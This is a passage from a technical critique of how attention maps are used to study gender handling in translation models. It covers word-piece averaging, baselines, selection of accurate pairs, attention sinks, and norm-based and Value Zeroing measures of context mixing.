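In an encoder, every piece of a word can attend to the entire sentence. The last piece therefore lacks the advantage it has in a decoder-only model, where it is the only piece that can attend to the whole word. The first piece often carries most of a word's meaning ("librar" indicates the job more clearly than "ian"), but the model doesn't necessarily store gender there.

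The maximum would catch the head in the example, but it favours nouns with many pieces. Imagine a head in which every piece gives the pronoun a weight of either 0.02 or 0.20, at random with equal probability. The average score is 0.11 for nouns of one piece, 0.155 for nouns of two pieces, and about 0.18 for nouns of three. The maximum rises with the number of pieces even though the weights follow the same distribution for every noun, while the mean stays at 0.11 on average.

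It would be better to measure where the decoder attends than to assume it. One could weight each piece of the noun by the cross-attention it receives when the decoder chooses the article. If those shares were 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the combined weight in the example would be 0.052. If their order were reversed, it would be 0.22. The same three encoder weights can thus give a small or large total depending on the decoder's cross-attention, which the encoder map leaves out. This total still combines only attention weights, so it does not account for the value vectors.

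Gender information can also pass between pieces of a word in later layers, just as it can between words. The one head that stood out in OPUS-MT was in layer 2 of 6, which leaves four more layers for this to happen. A low attention weight from the first piece to "she" therefore doesn't mean that the first piece ends up without gender information.

Software can hide the choice. Inseq, a toolkit that scores how much each input token matters to a model's output, has a component that merges scores over word pieces. Inseq's *Attributing Multilingual MT Models* uses this component in an English-to-Italian translation example. Someone who reads only the merged scores can't tell whether a noun's weight is spread evenly over its pieces or is nearly all on one piece.

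### When the attending word is Italian

In their study of decoder-only models, Manna and colleagues gave the Italian article the same weight as each token of the noun in their average, so the article counts for less when the noun is split into more tokens.

Suppose that the weight on "she" is 0.40 for the article and 0.05 for each piece of the noun. If the noun is one token, the average over the phrase is 0.225. If the noun has three pieces, the average falls to about 0.14, although the article's weight hasn't changed. Leaving the article out would give 0.05 in both cases and miss the article's higher weight.

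The weight of 0.19 that Manna and colleagues report for head 10 in TowerInstruct is hard to interpret because it is an average over tokens. For an article plus a noun split into two pieces, it could mean 0.19 on each of the three tokens, or 0.57 on the article and 0 on the noun. Equal weights would suggest that the head keeps attending to the pronoun after the article has made the gender plain. Weight on the article alone would fit a head that helps to choose between "la" and "il". Separate figures for the article and the noun would distinguish the two cases.

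Italian grammar adds two complications. After the shortened article "l'", gender first appears in the noun. In "l'infermiera" and "l'infermiere" (the female and the male nurse), it is chosen at the step that produces the ending. Italian also fuses articles with many prepositions, so "to the librarian" becomes "alla bibliotecaria" or "al bibliotecario". Manna and colleagues list the articles they matched as "il, lo, la, etc." and don't say whether fused forms count. If fused forms don't count, the average for "alla bibliotecaria" covers only the tokens after the choice of gender.

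### The uniform baseline

Manna and colleagues based their threshold for encoder heads, 1/13 or about 0.08, on the average number of words in a sentence. But a head divides its attention among tokens, and a sentence always has more tokens than words.

The librarian sentence has 13 words, and the full stop brings the count to 14 tokens. NLLB-200 adds a source-language code and an end marker, for a total of 16. The Hugging Face page for mBART-50 gives the same format. If the tokenizer splits "librarian" and "analyst" into two pieces each, the total rises to 18. The uniform share is then 1/18, or about 0.056, which is nearly 30% below the published threshold.

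In general, if a sentence has $T$ tokens and the cue has $c$ pieces, a head with even attention gives the cue

$$\frac{c}{T}\ \text{under the sum rule},\qquad \frac{1}{T}\ \text{under the mean rule}$$

The sum and mean rules give the same ratio of a head's attention to uniform attention when each score is compared with its matching baseline. In a sentence of 18 tokens, the split cue from the earlier example scores 0.20 against a baseline of 0.111 under the sum rule, and 0.10 against 0.056 under the mean rule. Both scores are 1.8 times their baselines. Averaging over a cue's pieces is misleading when someone compares the result with the score of an unsplit cue or with a baseline that counts words instead of tokens.

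The baseline should also be the average of each sentence's uniform share, not the uniform share for a sentence of average length. For example, sentences of 9 and 27 tokens have uniform shares of 0.111 and 0.037, which average 0.074, while a sentence of their average length, 18 tokens, has a uniform share of 0.056. The difference would be small for WinoMT because its sentences vary less in length. Dividing each weight by the uniform share for its own sentence before averaging avoids the problem.

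The heads that stood out in the encoder maps still stand out, since a head well above 0.08 is even further above 0.056. But the maps may have missed others. A head at 0.07 would fall below the published threshold even though it gives the pronoun about a quarter more than an equal share. Averaging over the noun's pieces can also hide a head in which only one piece attends to the pronoun. Both problems lead to undercounting, so it is risky to conclude from the maps that OPUS-MT handles gender in a single head.

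The markers raise another difficulty, because many heads give them far more than an equal share of attention. One remedy is to drop the markers and rescale the remaining weights. If the markers take 0.50 of the attention in a row, a weight of 0.06 on "she" becomes 0.12 of the attention that goes to the sentence itself. Clark and colleagues ignored BERT's markers when they picked the most attended word, and found that this made little difference to the accuracy of most heads. But they were ranking words, and removing the markers doesn't change the order of the other words. Rescaling matters more with a fixed threshold, because it can move a head from one side of the threshold to the other.

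The position of a marker can also matter. According to Hugging Face, an update in April 2023 moved NLLB-200's source-language code to the front of the sentence, and an option restores the old behaviour. A marker at the front shifts every later token by one place, so a program that relied on fixed positions could read the weight on "because" instead of the weight on "she". Matching the text of the tokens, as Manna and colleagues did, avoids this error, but anyone repeating the measurement should still record which format they used, since the order of tokens may affect the weights themselves.

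For decoder-only models, the uniform share is much smaller, because attention is also divided among the tokens of the instruction and the Italian so far. If these and the English sentence come to 40 tokens, the uniform share is 0.025. The weights of 0.11 to 0.19 in heads 10 and 25 are then between four and eight times the uniform share, while the weights from the other person's noun, 0.01 to 0.04, are close to it. Compared with 1/13, the weight of 0.11 would look only modestly raised.

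### Do feminine nouns have more tokens?

Unequal splitting would be most troublesome if it followed gender. In *Exploring the Impact of Training Data Distribution and Subword Tokenization*, Eluz, Limisiewicz and colleagues (2023) tested for this in OPUS-MT and mBART-50 when translating from English into German, Spanish and Hebrew. Three native speakers of each language translated 40 English professions into masculine and feminine forms with the same stem, such as "Arzt" and "Ärztin" for a German doctor. The team kept the pairs that at least two speakers proposed, with a few exceptions in Hebrew, and counted the tokens in each form.

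In all three languages, feminine forms tended to have more tokens than masculine ones. OPUS-MT's tokenizers kept few feminine forms whole, and mBART's kept almost none. Forms that go against the stereotype for a profession also had more tokens than forms that fit it, but the difference was smaller. The gap between feminine and masculine forms was narrower in Spanish, which often changes an ending ("consejero", "consejera") where German adds one.

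Eluz and colleagues then asked whether the extra tokens lead to worse translations. For each pair of forms in OPUS-MT, they correlated the difference in token count with the difference in accuracy on WinoMT. A negative correlation means the form with more tokens tends to be less accurate.

| | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of forms collected | 67 | 45 | 54 |
| Correlation, masculine against feminine form | −0.25 (p = 0.09) | −0.21 (p = 0.20) | −0.11 (p = 0.50) |
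| Correlation, stereotypical against anti-stereotypical form | −0.37 (p = 0.010) | −0.37 (p = 0.024) | −0.41 (p = 0.008) |
| Test for a link between tokens and accuracy, given frequency | p = 0.78 | p = 0.62 | p = 0.39 |

All six correlations are negative, but only the three for stereotypes are statistically significant at the 5% level. Even those may not be due to splitting. A form that is rare in the training text is likely to get more tokens, and the model also has fewer chances to learn it. Eluz and colleagues estimated each form's frequency from a sample of about a million sentences per language, drawn from OPUS-MT's training collection. After controlling for frequency, they found no significant link between the number of tokens and accuracy. With a few dozen pairs per language, that result can't rule out a small effect.

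They also intervened on the models, which gives more direct evidence. They fine-tuned OPUS-MT's token embeddings (the learned vectors with which tokens enter the model) on equal numbers of "He is the..." and "She is the..." sentences. In one version, they first added every profession form to the vocabulary so that none of them would split. For German, this version raised gender accuracy from 62.2% to 67.8% and cut the gap between masculine and feminine forms from 9.6 points to 1.1. But fine-tuning without the new vocabulary had already closed most of the gap, and adding the words lowered BLEU, a standard score for translation quality, by more than 2 points. In Hebrew, the new vocabulary made both the bias measures and BLEU worse than fine-tuning alone. The balanced sentences seem to account for most of the improvement. However, the German gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical cases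 grew from 12.5 to 21.7 points in the version with the added words.

Eluz and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Libovický, Schmid and Fraser that supports the same conclusion. In that study, character-level systems had about as much gender bias in Czech and German as subword systems, even though feminine forms in those languages have relatively more characters.

### Where unequal splitting could mislead

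Splitting words into pieces can distort an attention measurement even if it doesn't affect translation quality. In the encoder study, however, the comparison between masculine and feminine pronouns is fairly safe because the attending word is English. "Librarian" is spelled the same, and normally split the same way, in the "she" and "he" sentences. Both maps cover the same nouns, so the numbers of pieces match too.

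Comparisons between nouns don't have this protection. In a head where a noun's last piece gives the pronoun a weight of 0.30 and any earlier pieces give it 0.03, a noun of one token scores 0.30 and a noun of three scores 0.12. If the tokenizer split female-stereotyped professions more often, the head would appear to attend less to pronouns in sentences about those professions. The same problem affects comparisons between models, because each model has its own vocabulary and its own set of accurate pairs.

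In the decoder-only study, the attending word is Italian, and its masculine and feminine forms can differ in length. Italian often changes only the ending, as Spanish does, so "bibliotecario" and "bibliotecaria" may have the same number of tokens. But the feminine of "dottore" (doctor) is the longer "dottoressa". With the invented weights used for the article above, if "dottore" were one token and "dottoressa" three, "il dottore" would score 0.225 and "la dottoressa" 0.14, although both articles attend equally to the pronoun.

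Manna and colleagues found stronger attention to feminine pronouns, which is the opposite effect, so extra tokens of this kind can't explain their result. But if the later pieces of a noun attended more than the article did, longer feminine forms would raise the average, and some of the difference could come from tokenization. Comparing only pairs whose masculine and feminine forms have the same number of tokens would remove this possibility.

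## What an average over sentences and heads can hide

Each square in the encoder maps of Manna and colleagues is an average over many sentences. For head $h$ in layer $\ell$, it estimates

$$\mu^{(\ell,h)}=\mathbb{E}\left[\,a^{(\ell,h)}(s)\;\middle|\;s\text{ belongs to an accurate minimal pair}\right]$$

where $a^{(\ell,h)}(s)$ is the attention weight from the profession noun to the pronoun in sentence $s$, after averaging over the noun's pieces. In words, it is the weight to expect if someone picks a sentence at random from the pairs that the model translated correctly in both versions. Because each model has its own accurate pairs, the squares for OPUS-MT, NLLB-200 and mBART describe different sets of sentences.

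### Only the successes

By keeping only the accurate pairs, Manna and colleagues excluded about 94% of the pairs for OPUS-MT, 70% for NLLB-200 and 62% for mBART. As a result, nobody can tell from the maps whether attention to the pronoun is any higher when the model gets the gender right than when it gets it wrong. Two heads with invented weights show why this matters:

| Mean weight from the noun to "she" | Head A | Head B |
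|---|---|---|
| Accurate pairs | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Failed pairs in which the model wrote the masculine twice | 0.30 | 0.05 |

Heads A and B would have the same colour in the published maps. But head A attends to "she" even when the model produces the masculine "il bibliotecario", while head B does so mainly when the translation is feminine. Head B is therefore a much better candidate for helping to determine the translation's gender.

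The comparison should use the "she" sentences, because a model that defaults to the masculine also translates the "he" sentence correctly in most failed pairs. It should also stay within one profession at a time. Otherwise it would mostly compare "librarian" with "mechanic", whose vectors differ in many ways besides gender.

Tang, Sennrich and Nivre (2018), in *An Analysis of Attention Mechanisms*, made this kind of comparison for a different problem, the translation of German nouns with several meanings, such as "Stelle", which can be a job or a place. They sorted the English translations by how much cross-attention the noun received. The model chose the right meaning more often when the weight was higher, partly because it often left the noun untranslated at weights below 0.3, and these omissions counted as errors.

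A similar graph for gender would show how often the Italian noun is feminine at each level of attention to "she". A clear rise would show only a correlation, since a common noun might both attend strongly to pronouns and be easy to translate. A flat line would be strong evidence that the head does not influence the noun's gender.

Scoring errors also matter more when the analysis selects a small group of successes. If the program wrongly passed 1% of OPUS-MT's roughly 1,500 failed pairs, about 15 of the 97 pairs counted as accurate would be mistakes. An Italian speaker could check all 97 by hand.

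### Which pairs are in the average

The published percentages are enough to reconstruct the number of accurate pairs of each type, assuming 1,584 pairs in total.

| | OPUS-MT | NLLB-200 | mBART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate pairs | 97 | 479 | 609 |
| With a female-stereotyped profession | 80 | 331 | 377 |
| With a male-stereotyped profession | 17 | 148 | 232 |

For NLLB-200 and mBART, these whole numbers reproduce every published percentage to two decimal places, which would be unlikely if the total were wrong. OPUS-MT's stereotype shares fit 79 and 17 out of 96 pairs, one fewer than its MPA implies. Manna and colleagues don't explain the difference, but it is too small to matter here.

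A bigger problem is that the 17 pairs probably cover fewer than 17 professions, since WinoBias uses only 40 occupations and repeats them in different sentences. Any conclusion from the OPUS-MT maps about women in male-stereotyped professions therefore depends on a handful of nouns.

### Gender or agreement with the stereotype?

Since "she" fits the stereotype in most of the accurate pairs, a head that favours pronouns matching the stereotype could appear to favour feminine ones. A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that a head gives the pronoun an extra weight $g$ when it is feminine and an extra weight $c$ when it fits the stereotype. If $p$ is the share of accurate pairs with a female-stereotyped profession, the feminine average exceeds the masculine one by

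$$(g+pc)-(1-p)c=g+(2p-1)c$$

With the published shares, $2p-1$ is 0.65 for OPUS-MT, 0.38 for NLLB-200 and 0.24 for mBART. So if gender has no effect on a head's weights ($g=0$) but pronouns that fit the stereotype get 0.10 more weight, the feminine map will be brighter by 0.065, 0.038 and 0.024 respectively.

The existing data are enough to separate the two effects. The difference between "she" and "he" sentences can be computed separately for female-stereotyped professions, where it equals $g+c$, and male-stereotyped ones, where it equals $g-c$. The mean of the two differences is $g$, and half the gap between them is $c$. This calculation assumes that the effects add. It should work reasonably well for mBART, which has 232 male-stereotyped pairs, but for OPUS-MT one of the two differences would come from only 17 pairs.

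The stereotype may not be the whole explanation. If it were, and if $c$ were about the same in each model, NLLB-200 should have a larger gap between the two maps than mBART, but the gap was clearer in mBART. This is weak evidence because $c$ could easily differ between models.

### The same mean from different weights

A mean weight of 0.2 may come from a head that gives the pronoun 0.2 in every sentence, or from one that gives it 1.0 in a fifth of the sentences and nothing in the rest. The first head would always mix a little of the pronoun into the noun. The second would do so only in a fifth of the sentences, and it would be worth finding out what those sentences have in common.

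Attention weights in translation encoders look more like the second case. In *From Balustrades to Pierre Vinken*, Mareček and Rosa (2019) trained six models to translate among English, French and German, and plotted every encoder head for ten sentences per language pair. Most heads put nearly all of a token's attention on a single other token. Ten sentences is a small sample, but the pattern appeared in nearly every head.

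Cross-attention weights can vary just as widely. In the last decoder layer of the Transformer that Tang and colleagues studied in 2018, the weights on ambiguous nouns were spread almost evenly from 0.1 to 1. The average weight for that layer would therefore be close to the actual weight for few of the nouns.

Such variation also makes the mean less certain. In the all-or-nothing case, the weights have a standard deviation of 0.4. OPUS-MT's 97 pairs contain 194 sentences, which gives a standard error of $0.4/\sqrt{194}\approx 0.03$ and a 95% confidence interval from about 0.14 to 0.26. For the 17 "she" sentences about male-stereotyped professions, the interval would run from about 0.01 to 0.39. Manna and colleagues publish no intervals. The intervals above are too narrow if sentences with the same noun have similar weights. One could account for this by repeatedly drawing whole professions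 at random, with repeats, and measuring how much the mean varies between draws.

Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021), in *The heads hypothesis*, found that uneven weights can change conclusions about what a head does. They studied BERT and began by correcting for sentence length. If $S$ is the set of tokens that a head supposedly attends to, and the input $I$ has $|I|$ tokens, the score for token $t$ is

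$$\beta(t,I)=\frac{\sum_{j\in S}a_{tj}\,/\,|S|}{\sum_{j\in I}a_{tj}\,/\,|I|}$$

For a one-token pronoun, $\beta$ is the attention weight divided by the uniform share, so a weight of 0.20 in an 18-token sentence gives a score of 3.6. Pande and colleagues computed such scores for 1,000 inputs from each of four language tasks. They assigned a role to a head only if a statistical test supported a mean score above 3. One head averaged above 3 but failed the test because a minority of very high scores had pulled its average up.

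Their test would be a good addition to the gender maps, but it concerns only the mean. It can't distinguish a head that always gives the pronoun a weight of 0.2 from one that gives it 1.0 in a fifth of the sentences and 0 in the rest. To tell them apart, a researcher needs to plot the individual weights, or at least report the share of sentences in which the weight exceeds, say, 0.5.

### Picking the brightest square

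Manna and colleagues looked for the heads that stood out among 48 in OPUS-MT and 192 in each of the other models. The highest of many noisy averages is usually higher than that head's true average, because chance helps decide which head ranks first.

To estimate how much chance could add to the highest average, suppose that every head had a true mean of 0.08, the level of even attention in the study, and that all weights were 0 or 1, which is the most variable they could be. With 194 sentences, the standard error would be about 0.02. The highest of 48 averages typically lies 2.2 standard errors above the true mean, so the brightest square in OPUS-MT would be about 0.12. It would be about 0.10 for NLLB-200 and mBART, which have more heads but also many more sentences.

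These estimates treat heads and sentences as independent, and repeated nouns would raise them somewhat. Even so, chance can't easily explain a head with an average of 0.3. The study shows averages as colours instead of numbers, so it is unclear whether any head reached that level. Chance is more likely to produce a high average in small subsets. Among the 17 "she" sentences about male-stereotyped professions, the highest average from 48 identical heads would typically be 0.23.

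The simplest remedy is to choose the head using half of the professions and report its weight for the other half. To test every head instead, a researcher could divide the usual 5% significance level by the number of heads, which gives about 0.001 for OPUS-MT and 0.0003 for the larger models. Pande and colleagues tested each head and role separately at the 5% level and describe no such correction. A correction would probably have changed their results little, since nearly all their p-values were close to 0 or 1.

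Some studies avoid choosing a head by averaging over all of them, which hides even more. If one head assigns the pronoun a weight of 0.80 and seven others assign it 0, the average is 0.10, the same as if all eight had assigned it 0.10. In their 2018 study, Tang and colleagues instead took the highest weight among the heads. This preserves the strong head's weight, but the resulting weights no longer sum to 1 and tend to grow with the number of heads. Manna and colleagues avoid both problems by showing every head separately.

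### Other reasons for a bright square

Suppose that a head does have a high average and that the value is reliable. It may still have nothing to do with gender.

Some heads attend by position. In *An Analysis of Encoder Representations in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, Raganato and Tiedemann (2018) trained models to translate from English into seven languages and found that encoder heads commonly attended to the token itself, the previous token, the next token or the end of the sentence. They also tried to recover each sentence's grammatical structure from the attention weights. The best of the 336 heads scored 38.9 out of 100, but a baseline that chained neighbouring words together scored 35.1, so the head's score alone would greatly overstate how much grammar its attention captures.

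In the librarian sentence, "she" comes two places after "librarian", so a head that always attends two places ahead would give the pronoun a weight of 1.0. In "The chief gave the housekeeper a tip because she was helpful", "she" comes four places after "housekeeper", and the same head would give it a weight of 0. If the pronoun were two places ahead in a fifth of the sentences, the head's average weight on the pronoun would be 0.2, even though the head represents nothing about pronouns.

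An encoder can also work well with mostly positional heads. Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2020), in *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, replaced seven of the eight heads in every encoder layer with fixed patterns such as "previous token" and left one head to learn. In a model with six encoder and six decoder layers, the BLEU score from English into German fell only from 25.02 to 24.63, a difference that was not statistically significant. A few wrong genders would hardly change BLEU, though. Raganato et al. also warn that purely local heads may make it harder to choose between word meanings, which often requires distant context, as gender does.

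A head may also attend to the same token from every word in a phrase. In about two thirds of the heads that Mareček and Rosa examined, several consecutive tokens all attended to the same token. If "the", "librarian" and "because" all attend to "she", the weight from "librarian" isn't specific to the noun, and comparing it with the weights from neighbouring words would show this. To check for an effect of distance, one could group the sentences by the number of tokens between noun and pronoun, or add a few words between them. Even a real link to grammar can be hard to separate from distance. In the BERT study by Pande and colleagues, an average of 71% of the heads that attended to grammatically related words also counted as local heads.

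Position is a better explanation for a bright square than for a difference between the masculine and feminine maps, because "he" and "she" appear in the same position in the two sentences of a pair.

A head might also attend from any noun to any pronoun, which is why the check with the second person's noun in the decoder-only study was useful. Comparing with ordinary nouns would also help. Tang, Sennrich and Nivre (2019), in *Encoders Help You Disambiguate Word Senses in Neural Machine Translation*, compared German nouns that have several meanings with nouns in general. Encoder attention from the ambiguous nouns went less to the nouns themselves and so more to their context. For gender, one could compare "librarian" with "sister". If the attention weight on "she" is just as high from "sister", the head probably doesn't attend from "librarian" to "she" because "librarian" lacks a gender.

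Finally, the maps pool five pronoun forms that don't match one to one across genders. "Her" corresponds to both "him" and "his", so the feminine map combines two forms and the masculine map three. A head that gives little weight to words that are always possessive might give 0.25 to "her" and "him" but only 0.05 to "his". In pairs that contrast "his" with "her", the pronoun in the feminine sentence would then get five times the weight, for a reason that has little to do with a masculine default. Manna and colleagues don't report how many sentences contain each form. Separate maps for "he" and "she", "him" and "her", and "his" and "her" would show whether this affects the results, with "he" and "she" giving the cleanest comparison.

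### Attention sinks

Because the weights in each row must sum to 1, a head has to attend to something even when no word is useful. Many heads then put most of their weight on a token with little content, called an attention sink. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) defines a sink as a token that receives a lot of attention but contributes little, so a high weight alone doesn't make a token a sink.

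In their May 2026 preprint *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, Mutisya and Mugane measured sinks in the same 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200 that Manna and colleagues used. They translated 1,000 English sentences into Swahili, Kikuyu, Somali and Luo and summed the cross-attention over all layers and heads. End markers, language codes and punctuation received 83% to 91% of it, and most of that went to the end marker. The words of the sentence received the remaining 9% to 17%. When Mutisya and Mugane translated 200 sentences into German, Turkish, Chinese and Hindi, the words received 17% to 20%.

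Mutisya and Mugane propose removing these tokens and rescaling what is left:

$$\mathbf{a}^{*}=\frac{\mathbf{a}\odot\mathbf{m}}{\sum_i a_i m_i}$$

Here $\mathbf{a}$ is a row of attention weights, and $\mathbf{m}$ has a 1 for each content token and a 0 for every other token. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying each weight by its token's 0 or 1. They apply the formula to every row before averaging.

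Some figures in the preprint contradict each other. In the text, content tokens receive 30% to 35% of the attention, but in the table it cites, they receive 9% to 17%. The language code receives 40% to 45% in the text and 2% or less in the table. The preprint also reports average entropies (a measure of how widely attention is spread) of 6.5 to 6.9 bits, but for sentences averaging 22.4 tokens, the average can't exceed $\log_2 22.4\approx 4.5$ bits. A large sink is plausible, because earlier studies found one in other translation models, but the exact percentages need an independent check.

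If the figures are roughly right, they could explain why Manna and colleagues saw no notable patterns in their cross-attention maps. If the words of a 13-word sentence share 20% of the attention, each gets about 0.015 on average. A pronoun with three times the average would still have a weight below 0.05, which would be hard to see on a colour scale that also covers much higher weights. Filtering the NLLB-200 maps might reveal a pattern.

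The preprint's percentages are for cross-attention, so they don't apply to the encoder maps. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) found that sinks must arise in different ways in different architectures, which is another reason for caution. Sinks can differ even between training runs. *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences* (2021) compared five trained translation models and found that one used the final punctuation mark to skip the source sentence, while others used the end marker. According to *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022), cross-attention to the end marker rises when the decoder relies more on the translation so far.

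Translation encoders probably have sinks as well, though the evidence is less precise. Raganato and Tiedemann found heads that attended to the end of the sentence, mostly after the first layer, and Mareček and Rosa found heads that attended almost exclusively to the final punctuation. Neither study measured what share of all encoder attention these tokens receive, or whether they contribute little enough to count as sinks. Anyone with the encoder weights from the gender study could calculate the attention share.

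An attention sink in the encoder could affect the comparison between "she" and "he". Let $r$ be the share of the noun's attention that goes to the sink (markers and punctuation), and $w$ the pronoun's share of the rest, so the pronoun's weight is $(1-r)w$. Suppose $w$ is 0.5 in both sentences, but $r$ is 0.40 in the "she" sentence and 0.70 in the "he" sentence. The pronoun's weight is then 0.30 for "she" and 0.15 for "he", but if we filter out markers and punctuation and rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1, it is 0.50 for both.

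Filtering would make the head appear to treat the two pronouns alike. It would hide the fact that the head becomes less active when the pronoun is "he", which is what one would expect if the masculine is the default. Filtering can also exaggerate small weights. If a head gives 0.99 of its attention to the end marker and 0.008 to "she", the filtered weight for "she" is 0.80. Mutisya and Mugane recommend reporting raw and filtered values side by side, and an encoder map would also need to show the sink's share of attention for each head.

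## Why an attention weight is not the pronoun's contribution

Even after the end marker is removed and the row is rescaled, the attention weights are still multipliers, and the vectors they multiply differ from word to word in both length and direction.

### Weight times length

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write one head's addition to token $i$ as

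$$y_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,f(x_j),\qquad f(x)=(xW^V+b^V)\,W^O$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector of token $j$ as it enters the layer. The matrix $W^V$ and the constants $b^V$ turn it into the value vector, and $W^O$ is this head's part of the matrix that the layer applies to the joined outputs of its heads. The paper measures token $j$'s contribution by the length, or norm, of its term in the sum, $\|a_{ij}f(x_j)\|$. Since a weight is never negative, this equals the weight times the length of $f(x_j)$.

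With invented numbers, the row for "librarian" in one head might be:

| | librarian | she | knows | end marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Length of the transformed vector | 3.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Contribution (norm) | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

The end marker gets more than half of the attention but adds only about a quarter as much as "she".

Kobayashi and colleagues found this pattern in BERT, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT's separator marker gets large weights, but its transformed vector tends to be shorter where its weight is higher. On a scale from −1 to 1, the rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for the separator and −0.06 for ordinary words, whose weight and length were therefore almost unrelated.

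Length matters less when comparing two ordinary words. The transformed vectors in a head typically lay within 22% of their average length. A vector at the top of that range is about 1.6 times as long as one at the bottom, which isn't enough to reverse a threefold difference in weight. But in one head, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

Common words also tended to have shorter transformed vectors (the rank correlation between a word's frequency rank and its vector length was 0.75), but their attention weights showed no such pattern. Pronouns are very common, so if translation encoders behave like BERT in this respect, "she" would tend to add less than a rarer word with the same attention weight.

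Additions from different heads can also cancel. If one head moves the noun's vector by 0.5 in some direction because of "she", and another moves it by 0.4 the opposite way, the layer adds only 0.1. To score a whole layer, Kobayashi and colleagues therefore add the heads' vectors before measuring the length. A map with one square per head can't show this cancellation, whether it plots weights or norms.

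### Norms in a translation model

Kobayashi and colleagues also tested norms on translation, though in cross-attention rather than the encoder. They trained a German-English Transformer five times. To guess which German word each English word translates, they took the one with the highest cross-attention weight, or the highest norm, and compared these guesses with alignments made by people. The alignment error rate is lower when the guesses match the human alignments more closely.

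| Alignment error rate in the best layer | Weights | Norms |
|---|---|---|
| For the word the decoder is about to produce | 47.7% | 41.4% |
| For the word it has just produced | 29.8% | 25.0% |

Norms did better in both cases. Their 25.0% error rate is even lower than the 28.4% of fast_align, the aligner in the WinoMT scoring program. Norms did better mainly because the end marker often had the highest weight but a short transformed vector. *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences* reports value vectors of almost zero length for the end marker in a similar German-English model. When that study set the weights on the end marker and the final punctuation to zero, the error rates fell to 39.3% and 23.5%, slightly lower than with norms. Filtering the weights therefore provides most of the improvement that norms gave on this test.

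The alignment test is also a poor guide to gender, because a correct alignment links "bibliotecaria" to "librarian". If a cross-attention head drew on "she" to produce "bibliotecaria", the test would count that as an error.

### Adding the old vector

The residual connection adds the noun's old vector to whatever the heads compute, and the layer then normalises the sum. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, extended the norms to cover both steps. The residual is easy to include because it is one more term in the sum. For layer normalisation they use the fact that it can be split over a sum $y=\sum_j y_j$:

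$$\text{LN}(y)=\sum_j g(y_j)+\beta,\qquad g(y_j)=\frac{y_j-m(y_j)}{s(y)}\odot\gamma$$

Here $m(y_j)$ is the mean of the numbers in $y_j$, $s(y)$ is the standard deviation of the numbers in the whole sum, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. The split involves no approximation, so every token gets its own piece of the result. The context-mixing ratio then compares the piece that comes from other tokens with the piece that comes from the token itself:

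$$r_i=\frac{\|\text{from other tokens}\|}{\|\text{from other tokens}\|+\|\text{from token } i\|}$$

Kobayashi and colleagues computed the ratio for 32 versions of BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model. The averages for the two base models depend heavily on what the calculation includes:

| Included in the calculation | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Weights and transformed vectors | 85.2% | 84.4% |
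| Weights, with the residual assumed to count for half | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Weights, transformed vectors and the residual | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| All of these and layer normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

When the residual connection and normalisation are included, less than a fifth of a token's new vector comes from its context, whereas the attention weights alone suggest that nearly all of it does. Even if "she" supplied all of the context for "librarian" in such a layer, it would account for only about a fifth of the new vector for "librarian".

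The 18.8% figure cannot be assumed to hold for OPUS-MT. Smaller models mixed more (37% in BERT-tiny, against 15% in BERT-large), and all 32 models were trained to fill in masked words, whereas translation encoders are not. Most words in BERT's input are unmasked and require little information from their neighbours. In the middle and later layers, tokens replacing masked words took more from their context, between 19% and 30%.

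A low ratio in one layer also doesn't mean that context matters little overall. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), discussed next, points out that after the first layer, the old vector already contains context from the layers below. By layer 5, the residual connection at "librarian" may be preserving the gender that "she" supplied in layer 2. Small shares of context also add up across layers. If each of six layers kept 81% of the previous vector, only about 28% of the original would remain.

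### Value Zeroing

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduces a measure called Value Zeroing, which covers the entire layer, including the feed-forward network. To find how much "librarian" depends on "she" in a given layer, the procedure runs the layer once as normal. It then replaces the value vector of "she" with zeros in every head and computes the layer's output for "librarian" again. The score is the cosine distance between the two outputs:

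$$C_{ij}=1-\cos\left(\tilde x_i^{\,\neg j},\,\tilde x_i\right)$$

Here $\tilde x_i$ is the normal output for token $i$, and $\tilde x_i^{\,\neg j}$ is the output without the value vector of token $j$. The distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and grows as the angle between them increases.

The queries and keys don't change, so the attention weights don't either. Changing the token's input vector would alter its key as well as its value. The softmax would then redistribute the attention, and the score would reflect both the loss of the pronoun's information and changes in how much the noun attends to other tokens.

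Norms measure how much a token adds to the sum, while Value Zeroing tests whether the output changes when that addition is removed. The feed-forward network can make their results very different. Suppose one unit in that network outputs zero unless its input exceeds 1, and "she" raises the input from 0.7 to 1.2, which switches the unit on. Another word's addition has the same norm but raises a similar unit's input from −3.0 to −2.5, so that unit stays off. The residual connection carries both additions forward, but only "she" changes what the feed-forward network computes.

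The study tested Value Zeroing on 2,138 sentences about grammatical number in English, such as one where a masked verb must be "do" because its subject is "pictures". Only one word in each sentence determines the answer, and BERT chose correctly 96% of the time, so a good measure should give that word a high score. Value Zeroing did this more than the other methods compared, while raw attention weights did worse than random scores.

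Two further tests produced rank correlations. In the first, a simple classifier predicted "singular" or "plural" from the masked word's vector in each layer. The correlation shows whether the classifier did better in the layers where a measure gave the deciding word a high score. The second test compared each measure, combined over all layers, with how much the probability of the right answer dropped when a word was blanked out.

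| | Agreement with the classifier, original / fine-tuned BERT | Agreement with blanking out, original / fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.10 / 0.08 | −0.10 / −0.07 |
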